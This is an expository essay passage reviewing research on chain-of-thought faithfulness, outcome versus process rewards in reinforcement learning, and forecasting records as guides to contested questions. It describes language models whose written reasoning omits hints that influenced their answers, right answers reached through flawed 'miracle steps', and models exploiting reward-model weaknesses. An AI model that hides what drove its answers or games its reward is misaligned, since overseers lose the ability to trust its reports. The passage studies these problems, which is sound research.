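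The gains depend heavily on the task and the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler on another open model, Qwen3-235B. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers after seeing ten examples, Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while words such as the names of animals and fruits lowered it to near zero, partly because the model abandoned the required answer format. It scored close to zero on multi-step arithmetic with any filler. *Think Fast* (2026) tested leading models on a range of benchmarks and found that filler had almost no overall effect, though repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models somewhat.

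A model can reach a right answer through computation that does not appear in its written text. On current evidence, though, filler dots are a poor substitute for written reasoning on most questions.

### When the answer comes first

A model that gives its answer before its written reasoning can't have derived the answer from that text. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately used this order in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*. Their method, MATCHA, makes small changes to a question and looks for cases where the answer stays right but the explanation goes wrong.

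In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. A small model correctly answered 16, but then misread a meaningless fragment in the altered question as another child with 2 balloons and reached 18 in its explanation.

After the researchers' change, five small models still gave the right answer, but with an explanation that an AI judge considered wrong, on between 4 and 14 per cent of the questions each had originally answered correctly. Many other answers became wrong, and among those that stayed right, the share with a wrong explanation was about 6 to 23 per cent. However, the judge was GPT-3.5, an old model, and a mismatch is easier when a model answers before it explains. The result is a good reason to distrust explanations that a model adds after its answer, but it is much weaker evidence about models that write their reasoning first.

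### What models can't do without writing

If written reasoning contributed little to a model's answers, models should do nearly as well without it. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested this on puzzles in which a model assigns five values to five items. The clues rule out some pairings and leave two, four or six valid solutions. Four open models solved most of the puzzles when they could write out their reasoning, but the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points when they had to answer immediately.

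Part of the fall may come from other changes in the set-up, since the models also had a short limit on their answers and no second attempt. Two of them still solved roughly 35 to 45 per cent of the puzzles, whereas a random assignment would be valid at most 5 per cent of the time. Those two could evidently do some of the work without writing it out, but not nearly enough to match their usual performance.

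The researchers then looked at when the models settled on an answer. They took 24 solutions by each of three models, cut each solution off after every tenth of its length, and had the model finish each shortened version 16 times. The typical solution had to run for 40 to 80 per cent of its length, depending on the model and the puzzle, before 90 per cent of the continuations ended in the original answer. If the steps did not matter, the continuations should have agreed as much near the start as near the end. Agreement also rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial assignment, where a model writes something like "Suppose E4 = V2".

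This is good evidence that the text influences which answer the model gives, but weaker evidence about when the model could first have given a valid answer, because the puzzles had several solutions and the models favoured some of them from the start. Hou and Tang call this part of their work exploratory.

Models also usually settled on an answer near the end of their reasoning in arithmetic problems, which have one right answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) interrupted models at successive points and counted an answer as settled only if they gave it correctly from then on. A model could often answer correctly before writing anything, then answer wrongly partway through its reasoning and correctly again later. Someone who tested such a model only at the start might conclude that the written steps did not contribute to its answer.

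Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. They could then shorten the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with hardly any loss of accuracy. Both this study and the arithmetic study found that part of the reasoning is important, but they disagree about where that part ends. They used different tasks and different definitions of settling. The arithmetic study's definition allows no later lapse, so it will naturally put the point later. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the difficulty of the task also affects how much a model relies on its steps.

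Difficulty may explain why models so often fail to mention hints in hint tests. In August 2025, Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR argued that written reasoning may be highly informative despite its "unfaithfulness". According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), their point is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can follow a hint that names option C without writing anything about it, because this requires no working, but a puzzle with five unknowns usually does. On this view, low rates of mentioning hints are a poor guide to how faithful a model's written reasoning is on hard problems.

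Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, it may not use the text in the way a reader would understand it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard written reasoning as an "externalized computational state", more like the contents of a calculator's memory than a report. A wrong number in such a text might do no harm if the model doesn't use it as a number in later calculations. METR's argument therefore gives grounds for thinking that the text matters on hard problems, but not for taking every sentence literally.

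### Kambhampati, Mitchell and Bubeck

Kambhampati thinks that people mistake models' written reasoning for thoughts. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group's position paper, points out that developers usually reward the answer and ignore the text before it. He told Quanta Magazine that models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In this view, the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may help but their meaning is largely incidental. He adds that describing their real steps before solving a problem would be harder for models than guessing the solution, given how they learn. He does acknowledge that models succeed, and said "we are in wondrous times" in response to OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem.

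The maze experiments fit this account well. The evidence from larger models fits it less well, at least if the account implies that the words hardly matter. Filler dots do almost nothing for leading models on most benchmarks, and removing the highest-scoring steps from Nemotron's solutions ruined its accuracy. Kambhampati could reply that retrieval works better with the right prompts. But if the right prompt for retrieving 4,042 is a line containing 3,760 and 282, then his account predicts the same result in all of these tests as the ordinary account, that the model adds the two numbers. Telling them apart would require problems unlike anything in the training data.

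OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of its model's chain of thought for the unit distance proof. Two human experts produced the summary with the help of another model. Sébastien Bubeck, who holds that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, told Quanta that anyone can look at the chain of thought, but readers can't use a rewritten summary to test whether one step led the model to the next. Mathematicians can still check from the proof itself whether the argument is sound.

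Bubeck's point about the age of the evidence is stronger. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in small or open models may not occur in the newest ones. A new proof is also hard to explain by the crudest shortcuts, since the model had no published answer to recall and nobody could have hinted at one. The model therefore probably did some competent computation, but the proof doesn't show how much of that computation went through the written reasoning.

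Melanie Mitchell makes the more modest claims that written reasoning improves results, that it isn't necessarily faithful, and that much of it is unnecessary. The experiments support all three. The claims are compatible because a text can include a few steps the model needs and many it doesn't, while omitting a hint that also influenced the answer. Mitchell also told Quanta that people naturally anthropomorphize when they react to language.

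Outsiders can run most of these tests on open models such as Kimi-K2.6, whose raw reasoning text they can read and edit, but not on the models Bubeck has in mind, because OpenAI withholds that text.

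## What training on right answers does to reasoning

Kambhampati observed that developers usually reward a model's answer and ignore the text before it, which raises the question of how such training affects that text. The training method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries something, receives a score (the *reward*) and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer.

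### Rewarding the answer

Suppose a model is learning to simplify fractions and the question is 16/64. In one common version of the method, the model writes a group of solutions, say eight. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

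Suppose two of the eight solutions divide the top and bottom by 16, two strike out the sixes, and four reach a wrong number. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution +1 and each wrong one −1. The two solutions that strike out the sixes therefore get the same +1 as the two sound ones.

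Striking out a digit shared by the numerator and denominator gives a wrong answer for most fractions, and training on right answers then makes the trick less probable. A model trained on all kinds of fractions should therefore learn to avoid it. If the training set contains only fractions like 16/64 and 166/664, the trick always works and receives as much reward as division.

### Why sound solutions usually gain

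Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome reward favours sound reasoning even though it never looks at it. Let p be the share of solutions to a question that are sound, α the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does (the accidental success rate, g). If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average results in a large group are

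sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed solutions: −p(α − β)/σ

For example, if sound solutions reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed ones 20 per cent, and 30 per cent of solutions are sound, then 41 per cent of all solutions reach the right answer. A right answer gets about +1.2 and a wrong one about −0.8. Sound solutions therefore average +1.0 and flawed ones −0.4, so training makes sound solutions more common.

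The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call "logical coherence". A right answer is evidence of sound reasoning only if this assumption holds, since the likelihood ratio is α/β. Wen and colleagues admit that it can fail. A model's earlier training may have given it a bias that happens to produce the right answer, and outcome reward would then strengthen that bias.

The theorem also averages over all flawed solutions. In the example, a shortcut that works half the time does better than the group's 41 per cent, so it averages about +0.2. It therefore becomes more common even while flawed solutions as a whole become rarer. If the model never produces a sound solution to a question, p is 0, and training makes lucky flawed solutions more common and unlucky ones rarer.

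Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given enough attempts at each problem, models without this training solved as many problems as the same models after it, or more. They concluded that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues, whose argument this finding challenges, reply that many of the untrained models' successes are luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once.

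They therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. A small language model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. On this measure, a model trained with outcome reward stayed well ahead of its untrained version on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on a benchmark with many physics problems.

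Many attempts also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a model gets the right answer by flawed reasoning 20 times, and the judge wrongly passes one such solution in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 per cent. The trained model still scored highly when a solution had to pass every check, so the judge's mistakes are a less likely explanation for its lead.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model themselves, and the share of its right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily during training. But after 180 steps, nearly all its answers to the easier training questions were right, and a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws. Outcome reward can do little to correct these flaws, because when every answer in a group is right, no solution scores above the group's average.

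### Flaws that training leaves in place

Training can also stall on questions for which a model has mostly flawed ways of reaching the answer. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models by rewarding correct final answers, and tracked the questions that each model initially got right less than 10 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent to the end of training on 17 to 30 per cent of these questions, although the model sometimes got them right and received the reward.

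One such question is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The condition amounts to x + y ≤ 4 and z ≤ 4, so the region is a prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model's solution treated the region as a square with one corner at (0, 0, −8), although z can't be negative. It calculated an area of 256, multiplied it by 1/8 for a nonsensical reason, and got 32.

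GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, rated the reasoning behind right answers lower on these questions than on other hard questions, and the gap widened during training. Including one right solution in every group of eight did not help. The parameter changes that would make these solutions more probable had little in common with the changes needed for other questions, so progress on those questions did not carry over to these. In much longer training, the reward on some of these questions rose sharply while performance on new questions fell, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorize answers.

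*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that outcome reward increased the share of right answers from a model that answers questions about images. The share of answers that were both right and supported by the model's reasoning stayed the same, because right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more common. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example of such an answer, in which a model chose the correct option after reasoning that two magnets attracted each other, although the picture showed their south poles facing. The result on images doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' theorem, which covers only the questions used in training, but it does show that outcome reward does not always produce the improvement they saw on AIME.

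Better reasoning sometimes earns no extra reward because the model can answer correctly without it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. They cut its written reasoning short to measure how much its answers depended on that reasoning. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether a second model drew the same conclusion from the remaining text with and without the question.

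The answers came to depend less on the reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning text became less sufficient on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for the two measures, both improved without loss of accuracy.

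*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that outcome reward changes which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

### Rewarding the steps

A *process reward* scores the steps, either alone or together with the answer. It can penalize a solution for reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, even though the answer is right. It also gives more precise feedback than an outcome reward, but someone has to mark the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an outcome reward does not show which step caused success or failure.

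*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on word problems from GSM8K. The researchers trained models to imitate human solutions, to earn reward for right final answers, or to score well with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict marks. Some reward models learned from final answers and others from human marks on steps. Each model wrote 96 solutions to a question, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose between them. People then checked the reasoning behind a sample of right answers.

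| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from an answer-trained reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from a step-trained reward model | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
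| Imitation, then reward from an answer-trained reward model | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

With a majority vote, outcome reward and imitation led to almost the same number of wrong answers, but the reasoning behind right answers contained errors nearly twice as often after outcome reward. These figures are rough, since the 19.8 per cent for outcome reward would be 7.9 if both raters had to see an error and 31.7 if one was enough. Some of the errors were mild. In an example that Uesato and colleagues chose for its bad reasoning, the model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again to find how many face masks a man uses in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

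More surprisingly, reward models trained only on final answers rated individual steps well. Their ratings matched the human marks 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels they were trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. So when g is low, a reward model can learn a good deal about steps from final answers alone.

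OpenAI followed with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used harder competition problems and many more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The team tested only how well reward models could pick a solution with the right answer from many attempts, and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems, clearly beating the one trained on answers.

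In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained three reward models on the same solutions, marked in different ways. The model trained on final-answer marks did worst. The model trained on a single mark per solution from a large reward model that had examined the reasoning did better, and the model trained on marks for every step did best. Marking every step therefore helped partly because lucky answers no longer got credit and partly because the marks showed where the errors were. But Lightman and colleagues also measured success by final answers, so their results don't show how often the chosen solutions were sound.

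Human marks are expensive, especially where only experts can judge a step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an automatic substitute: a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's mark is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This method still judges steps by outcomes, so a false step can get a high mark. If a model writes that 47 × 80 is 3,960, then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer in seven of ten continuations, the false step gets a mark of 0.7. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such corrections and stops counting them in the step's favour.

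Reward models also make mistakes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that passing a wrong step is worse than failing a correct one, because it can train the model to repeat the wrong step, while failing a correct step mainly slows the search for a solution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model can learn to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, and proposes using programs to check the steps where possible. Lean already does this for formal proofs, but few tasks have such precise notation.

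Rewarding steps too heavily can also make solutions worse. When *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) rewarded a very small model only for its steps, the model frequently contradicted itself, perhaps because each step looked plausible alone and the solutions became longer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. At each step, its reward model estimates the chance that sound reasoning goes wrong and the chance that faulty reasoning is corrected. Because these estimates carry through to the end of the solution, the reward model can learn from a few marked steps and many final answers.

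### Miracle steps

Another option is to mark the whole solution. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (October 2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues studied cases where a four-billion-parameter model trained with outcome reward reached the right answer through a flawed solution. Four people examined the model's solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws into six kinds.

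| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from a few cases | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 (it turns out to be 2) | 34 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
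| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Miracle step | After some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |

The most common flaw, a neglected condition, is often the least serious, since one more line might repair the argument. A miracle step gives the reader no argument at all. A solution can also have several flaws. When asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then gave the correct pair without explaining where it came from. It checked the pair only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. It also made a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

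Some of the coincidences depend on the numbers in the question. In one problem, a process moves a point in three stages, and the model had to undo six repetitions of it. The model treated each stage as a full repetition, so it undid only two. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because applying this process twice returns every point to where it started. With five repetitions, the same mistake would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

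To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of the problems with other flaws. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers think the model had probably memorized some of the answers in its earlier training and jumped to them when its reasoning failed. But they describe the link as a correlation, and having the right answer among 64 candidates doesn't show that the model could pick it out.

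They also tested larger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 4 had flawed solutions, as did 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose questions likely to produce this kind of failure, so the rates don't measure how often these models' right answers come with flawed reasoning in general. All four models are also more than a year old.

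For the training experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point mark scheme, or *rubric*, for each problem, meant to suit any valid method. A small reward model learned to apply the rubrics as Gemini would. Mang and colleagues then trained the same four-billion-parameter model again, replacing the outcome reward with the rubric score and changing nothing else.

Each model had 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem. The model trained with outcome reward found the right answer at least once for about 58 per cent of the problems, but found it with a sound solution for only 26.7 per cent. The model trained with rubric reward found the right answer for about 84 per cent and did so with a sound solution for 62.6 per cent. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer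 and more detailed solutions.

The improvement in right answers suggests that the model learned more than a tidier way of writing. But the rubrics may also have passed on information from Gemini about the problems, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the stronger model used to create them. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound. Human checks found that its verdicts were generally accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model. The reward model was less reliable, since 17.6 per cent of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

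These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who compared a model trained with outcome reward to one trained without it. Outcome reward can improve a model's reasoning and still improve it less than a reward based on the reasoning itself.

### Training on wrong answers

Developers also use final answers to choose solutions for a model to imitate, often before reinforcement learning begins. They usually keep the solutions with right answers and discard the rest. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether solutions with wrong answers could also be useful for training. They had a larger model write solutions, sorted these by final answer, and trained smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

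On GSM8K, a two-billion-parameter model scored 29 per cent after training on human solutions, 38 per cent after training on solutions with right answers and 40 per cent after training on those with wrong answers. On competition problems from MATH, the corresponding scores were 17, 23 and 19 per cent. Right answers mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. There the model scored 36 per cent after training on solutions with right answers and 16 per cent after training on those with wrong answers.

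The human solutions came last even though they were correct. Chandra and colleagues think small models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions for MATH, the score rose from 17 to 20 per cent. Training on completely flawed solutions reduced the score to 8 per cent, so errors still did harm. These scores measure only whether the final answers were right, so they don't show which training led to the soundest reasoning.

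The wrong-answer solutions were useful partly because many of them were nearly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer solutions from the larger model. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer ones were fundamentally flawed.

In one question, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are three ways to take both mathematics courses, three to take only algebra and three to take only geometry, for a total of nine. The model also got nine, but by counting the three ways to take both mathematics courses three times. If the list had included one more non-mathematics course, its method would have given 12 instead of the correct 16.

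The larger model also wrote a solution to this question with the right approach but a small arithmetic mistake. Sorting by final answer discards this better solution and keeps the one that counts the same programmes three times.

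## Right conclusions as a guide to arguments on contested questions

Solutions can be sorted by their final answers only when somebody knows the answers. Nobody has an answer key for whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or what makes an action right, yet people still have to decide whose arguments on such questions to take seriously. One approach is to trust the people who were right about questions that now have answers. This relies on a broader inference from right answers than a school test does, because competence covers a particular range of questions and the open question may lie outside it.

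### The correct contrarian cluster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, proposed a version of this idea in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He starts by guessing that people who hold one unpopular view tend to hold others. For example, he expects someone who believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center to be more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But some unpopular views are right, and he wants to find the people who hold them for good reasons.

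His main example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. One person may accept it after learning the physics and weighing the arguments. Another may accept it because it would be fun if Jesus were Batman in one of the branches. If many-worlds is true, both people are right, but only the first is likely to be right about much else, because the habit of studying a subject and weighing the arguments should also help with other questions.

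Yudkowsky therefore suggests using several questions as anchors, each with an answer that he is sure of but that intelligent people still dispute. His three examples are that there is no God, that many-worlds is true, and that there could be no philosophical zombies (creatures physically identical to people but without consciousness). He is just as sure of natural selection, but doubts that it is the right kind of controversy. If 99 per cent of good reasoners and 97 per cent of everyone else accept it, learning that someone accepts it multiplies the odds that they are a good reasoner by only 1.02.

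He would then poll ten thousand educated people on a long list of unpopular views and see what else those who got the anchors right believe. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into it more closely rather than simply adopt their opinion. He prefers to examine the arguments themselves and writes that "meta should be spice, not meat".

Even if the anchors are correct, getting them right may be weak evidence that someone is right about the open question. Suppose that half the people polled are good reasoners, who get each anchor right 80 per cent of the time, and that the other half are right 50 per cent of the time. If successes are independent, three right answers raise the probability that someone is a good reasoner from 50 to 80 per cent. But if good reasoners are right about cold fusion 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per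 cent, the chance that this person is right about it rises only from 55 to 58 per cent, because good reasoning helps so little on that question.

Right answers on these anchors are probably not independent either. Yudkowsky points out that his three anchors have more in common with each other than with a subject like diet, perhaps because they all depend on logical, formal arguments. Someone might also pick up all three views from the same website. In that case, the three right answers count as one, and the probability that the person is a good reasoner rises only to 0.62.

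Adding anchors from other subjects would help with this, but Yudkowsky worries that a longer list is more likely to include a mistake. If he has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each anchor, independently of the others, he has an 86 per cent chance of being right about all three in a list of three, but only a 60 per cent chance of being right about all ten in a list of ten.

In the comments, one reader objected that people who can't follow the mathematics of quantum mechanics should give more weight to the opinions of physicists, many of whom reject many-worlds. Yudkowsky answered that an anchor must be true but can be difficult, and that respondents could get it right by trusting the right physicists. Another commenter complained that publishing the anchors encourages people to give the approved answers. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't use these questions to poll readers of his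 own site. That would protect one poll, but people have the same incentive wherever they know which answers earn respect.

### A general factor of correctness

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. The anchor method assumes a similar *general factor of correctness* for contested questions, meaning that people who are right about archaeology, for example, are also more likely than chance to be right about economics.

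To look for such a factor, we would have to rule out several things that resemble it. A person who accepts the expert consensus on everything will be right about most questions, but this doesn't show whether she could tell when the experts are wrong. Counting only departures from the consensus would solve this problem. We would also have to check that the factor isn't just intelligence or education. It could also be confused with *calibration*. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the things she calls 80 per cent likely turn out to be true, but she can still know very little.

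A few people who are wrong about everything can also make it look as if there were a general factor. Suppose that 950 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on any question, independently of their other answers, and that 50 people are always wrong. Those who were right on one question will be right on the next 60 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those who were wrong. The difference comes entirely from the 50, because being right on one question doesn't make any of the other 950 more likely to be right on the next. The apparent factor can therefore help us avoid people who are always wrong, but it can't help us choose among the rest.

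Departures from consensus can also be right for bad reasons. Geographers long supposed there was a great southern continent, partly because they thought something had to balance the land in the north. Ships sailed far south without finding it, and in 1814 the navigator Matthew Flinders wrote that there was "no probability" of finding another body of land nearly as large as Australia further south. Explorers first sighted Antarctica, which is larger than Australia, six years later. Flinders had better grounds for his false conclusion than the earlier geographers had for their true one, but a test that judged reasoning by whether it got Antarctica right would favour the geographers.

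### When each side uses its own answer key

A deeper problem is that Yudkowsky chose the anchors based on his own beliefs. A religious physicist who rejects many-worlds could choose the opposite answers, run the same poll, and find a different group of people to trust.

Suppose Ruth and Omar answer the same 100 contested yes-or-no questions. Each gets 80 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will typically agree on 68 questions, 64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong. If each marks both sets of answers by their own beliefs, each will give themselves 100 and the other 68, and conclude that the other is less reliable.

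Ruth doesn't solve the problem by admitting that she makes mistakes. If she treats each of her answers as only 80 per cent likely to be right, she will expect Omar to be right on 80 per cent of the 68 questions where they agree and on 20 per cent of the 32 where they don't, or about 61 in all.

| Ruth's way of marking | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers are the key | 100 | 68 |
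| Each of her answers has an 80% chance of being right | 80 | 61 |
| True answers | 80 | 80 |

The philosopher Adam Elga calls this sort of reasoning *bootstrapping* and considers it absurd. If two people judge a series of contests without learning the results, neither can discover that she is the better judge just by counting how often the other disagreed with her. Ruth's method would raise her opinion of her own judgement whether it was good or bad.

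David Christensen's *independence principle* rules out the method. It requires Ruth to assess Omar's reliability on a disputed question without relying on the reasoning behind her own answer. In Christensen's example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If both have been equally good at this in the past, neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from his own, and both should become much less confident.

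If Ruth applies the principle, she first decides on other grounds that she and Omar are equally reliable. Her confidence then rises to 94 per cent on the questions where they agree (64/68) and falls to 50 per cent where they disagree. This gives each of them the correct expected score of 80.

But the principle needs some independent information to start from, and 68 agreements don't provide it. The same number would result if Ruth were always right and Omar were right 68 per cent of the time, or the other way round. If a third person agreed more often with Ruth than with Omar, Ruth would probably be the more reliable of the two, provided that all three made their mistakes independently. On contested questions, though, people often belong to schools of thought, and the third person may agree with Ruth because they belong to the same one.

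Thomas Kelly objects that these rules give too little weight to the evidence itself. On his *right-reasons* view, if Ruth and Omar have the same evidence and only Ruth has assessed it correctly, she is entitled to keep her belief, because Omar's disagreement doesn't change what the evidence supports. This view avoids the odd result that someone who reasons well must give up a conclusion because an equally able person made a mistake. Kelly later held that other people's opinions count alongside the original evidence.

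But Omar also thinks he has assessed the evidence correctly. Kelly's view may be right about who is justified, but a third party who wants to know whom to trust can use it only by examining the arguments. The third party can apply Christensen's principle without doing so, but it gives little guidance on large questions, where so much is in dispute. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so Ann does not regard Beth as equally likely to be right and, in Elga's view, need not give her opinion equal weight. Ann is in effect using the related questions as anchors. Beth can do the same, so both can keep their opinions, but nobody else gains a reason to prefer either.

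### Forecasting records

Forecasts can be checked without relying on either side's judgment, because events eventually show who was right. They also offer the best evidence that some people have a lasting ability to get contested questions right. In a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events. Each year it named the most accurate 2 per cent superforecasters. About 70 per cent of them earned the title again the next year, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected from luck alone. The project put superforecasters in teams together, which may explain part of their continued success but can hardly explain all of it.

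Those questions mostly concerned events less than a year or so away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether such skill goes with particular views about the distant future. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The results are in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

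The two groups were almost equally accurate overall. On individual subjects, though, they did well and badly in different places:

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad | Faster than expected | 9.7% on average | 24.6% on average |
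| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened, and the other forecasts are medians. Someone who used the AI questions as anchors would trust the experts, while someone who used the two climate questions would trust the superforecasters. Yudkowsky's worry about anchors that are too alike also applies here.

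Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, a person who always expects things to go on as before will often be right by accident. That habit wouldn't help with the long-term questions, which were about whether something unprecedented will happen this century.

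The institute found that forecasters' short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards optimism or pessimism, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer either view.

This leaves open whether forecasting skill helps with long-term questions. Nobody knows yet which estimates for 2100 are right, so the study could not test whether accurate forecasters are better at predicting the distant future, only whether they agree with one another more than with the rest. That test was weak, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill and the participants differed little in accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, whereas educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard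 deviations below the median participant. More questions will have answers in 2030. For now, the record is a good reason to prefer either group to the general public on short-term questions, but it is very little help in choosing between the two on extinction.

### Yudkowsky's own record

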